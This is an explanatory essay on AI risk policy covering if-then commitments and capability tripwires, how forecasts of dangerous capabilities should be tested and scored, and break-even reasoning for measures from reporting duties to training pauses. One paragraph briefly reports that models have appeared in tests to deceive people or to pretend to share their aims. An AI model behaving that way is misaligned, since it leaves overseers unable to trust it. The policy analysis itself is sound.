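An if-then commitment lets people agree on how to respond to a dangerous capability without first agreeing on whether or when it will arrive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can both sign, because the second person expects the commitment to require little more than testing. Economic and disaster policy already use rules of this kind, such as benefits that rise automatically in a recession.

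The "if" in an if-then commitment is a *tripwire*, a capability that makes new safeguards necessary. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a model crosses it by giving an ordinary graduate, who might have $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance (perhaps above 10%) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model crosses it, the developer must ensure that determined users cannot obtain such advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model.

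Nobody can test this tripwire directly, because the test would involve making a weapon. Researchers can instead give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests are much simpler, such as written questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passes may also be far from it. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when tests show the capability is near. An if-then commitment reduces the need for forecasts but doesn't remove it, because developers would still have to estimate how long the safeguards will take to build.

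In a follow-up on how to choose tripwires, Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest from both industry leaders and governments, but interest does not ensure compliance. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines the conditions for a pause that a cautious person might have written in 2020. One is an AI that appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share their aims. Models have since done this in tests, and development has continued. This is weak evidence of a broken promise because the condition was invented afterwards, and Karnofsky had warned that early tripwires might soon look badly chosen. The post is still a fair reminder that people get used to things that would once have alarmed them.

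A further problem is that outsiders can test whether a model has crossed a tripwire more easily than they can judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the framework Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI could keep developing a model only if safeguards brought its risk below the "Critical" level. OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking would not in itself have broken this rule, which depended on the risk remaining after safeguards. A company can also rewrite its own commitment, as Anthropic did. Karnofsky expected from the start that voluntary promises would not be enough and that regulators would eventually have to enforce them.

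### What a forecast should supply

A forecast is of little use to a regulator unless it is about a capability that somebody can test. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will reach "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had put the chance at 96%. But the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which is poor evidence of whether AI can do people's jobs, let alone whether it is dangerous.

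The forecast should also give a range of dates with probabilities, including the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguards could be ready. In the worked example, a median of 24 months led to opposite decisions depending on the spread around it.

Officials need a scored record of past forecasts to know whether to believe those probabilities. If a forecaster gives many events a 16% chance, it would take about 45 independent forecasts to tell, with reasonable confidence, whether such events happen 16% or 31% of the time. Collecting that many is feasible for milestones that come due every few months, but more would be needed in practice because errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated.

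The weakest part of a forecast is usually its link to harm. It should explain who could use the capability, what else they would need, and how much likelier or worse the harm would become. Bommasani and colleagues recommend assessing *marginal* risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. A useful forecast might give a 30% chance that, by June 2028, a model will at least triple the share of novices who complete a set of virology tasks in a controlled trial. Biosecurity experts could then estimate how much such a result would raise the risk of an attack, with and without checks on synthetic DNA orders.

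Few forecasts meet all these conditions, and cheap policies do not need one that does.

### Matching the evidence to the cost

The break-even rule gives a rough scale. The costs below are invented, and each measure is assumed to prevent a loss of 5 if the capability arrives early.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even chance | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and whistleblower protection | 0.05 | 1% | A plausible route from the capability to serious harm |
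| Outside testing before release | 0.25 | 5% | Models that already show some of the necessary skills |
| Delaying a release or withholding weights | 1 | 20% | A warning sign in tests, or a dated forecast from people with a good record |
| Pausing the training of larger models | 3 | 60% | A strong forecast that the capability will arrive before safeguards, and reason to think the pause would help |

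The table overstates how much harm reporting duties prevent, which is little by themselves. Much of their value comes from helping a government learn more while it waits. If they prevented only a tenth of the loss, they would break even at 10%, so a government would also have to count the value of what it learns from them.

On these figures, a 24-month forecast could not justify a pause, however uncertain it was, because the chance of arrival before the deadline is below 50% when the median falls after it. The 12-month forecasts would justify one, with chances of 84% and 69%. Justifying a pause also requires evidence that the time would be used well, for example on safeguards that developers could finish before training resumed, and that rivals would not continue training in the meantime.

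A much larger possible loss would justify a pause at a much lower probability. If the loss were 500 instead of 5, a pause that cost 3 would break even at a chance of 0.6%, and almost any forecast would support it. Many advocates of a pause reason this way, and their conclusion follows if they are right about the stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such arguments to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists. An advocate can answer that refusing to estimate a catastrophic loss amounts to treating it as small. Evidence about how a capability would lead to harm, or about how much of that harm a pause would prevent, might narrow this disagreement. Better forecasts of when the capability will arrive cannot settle it.
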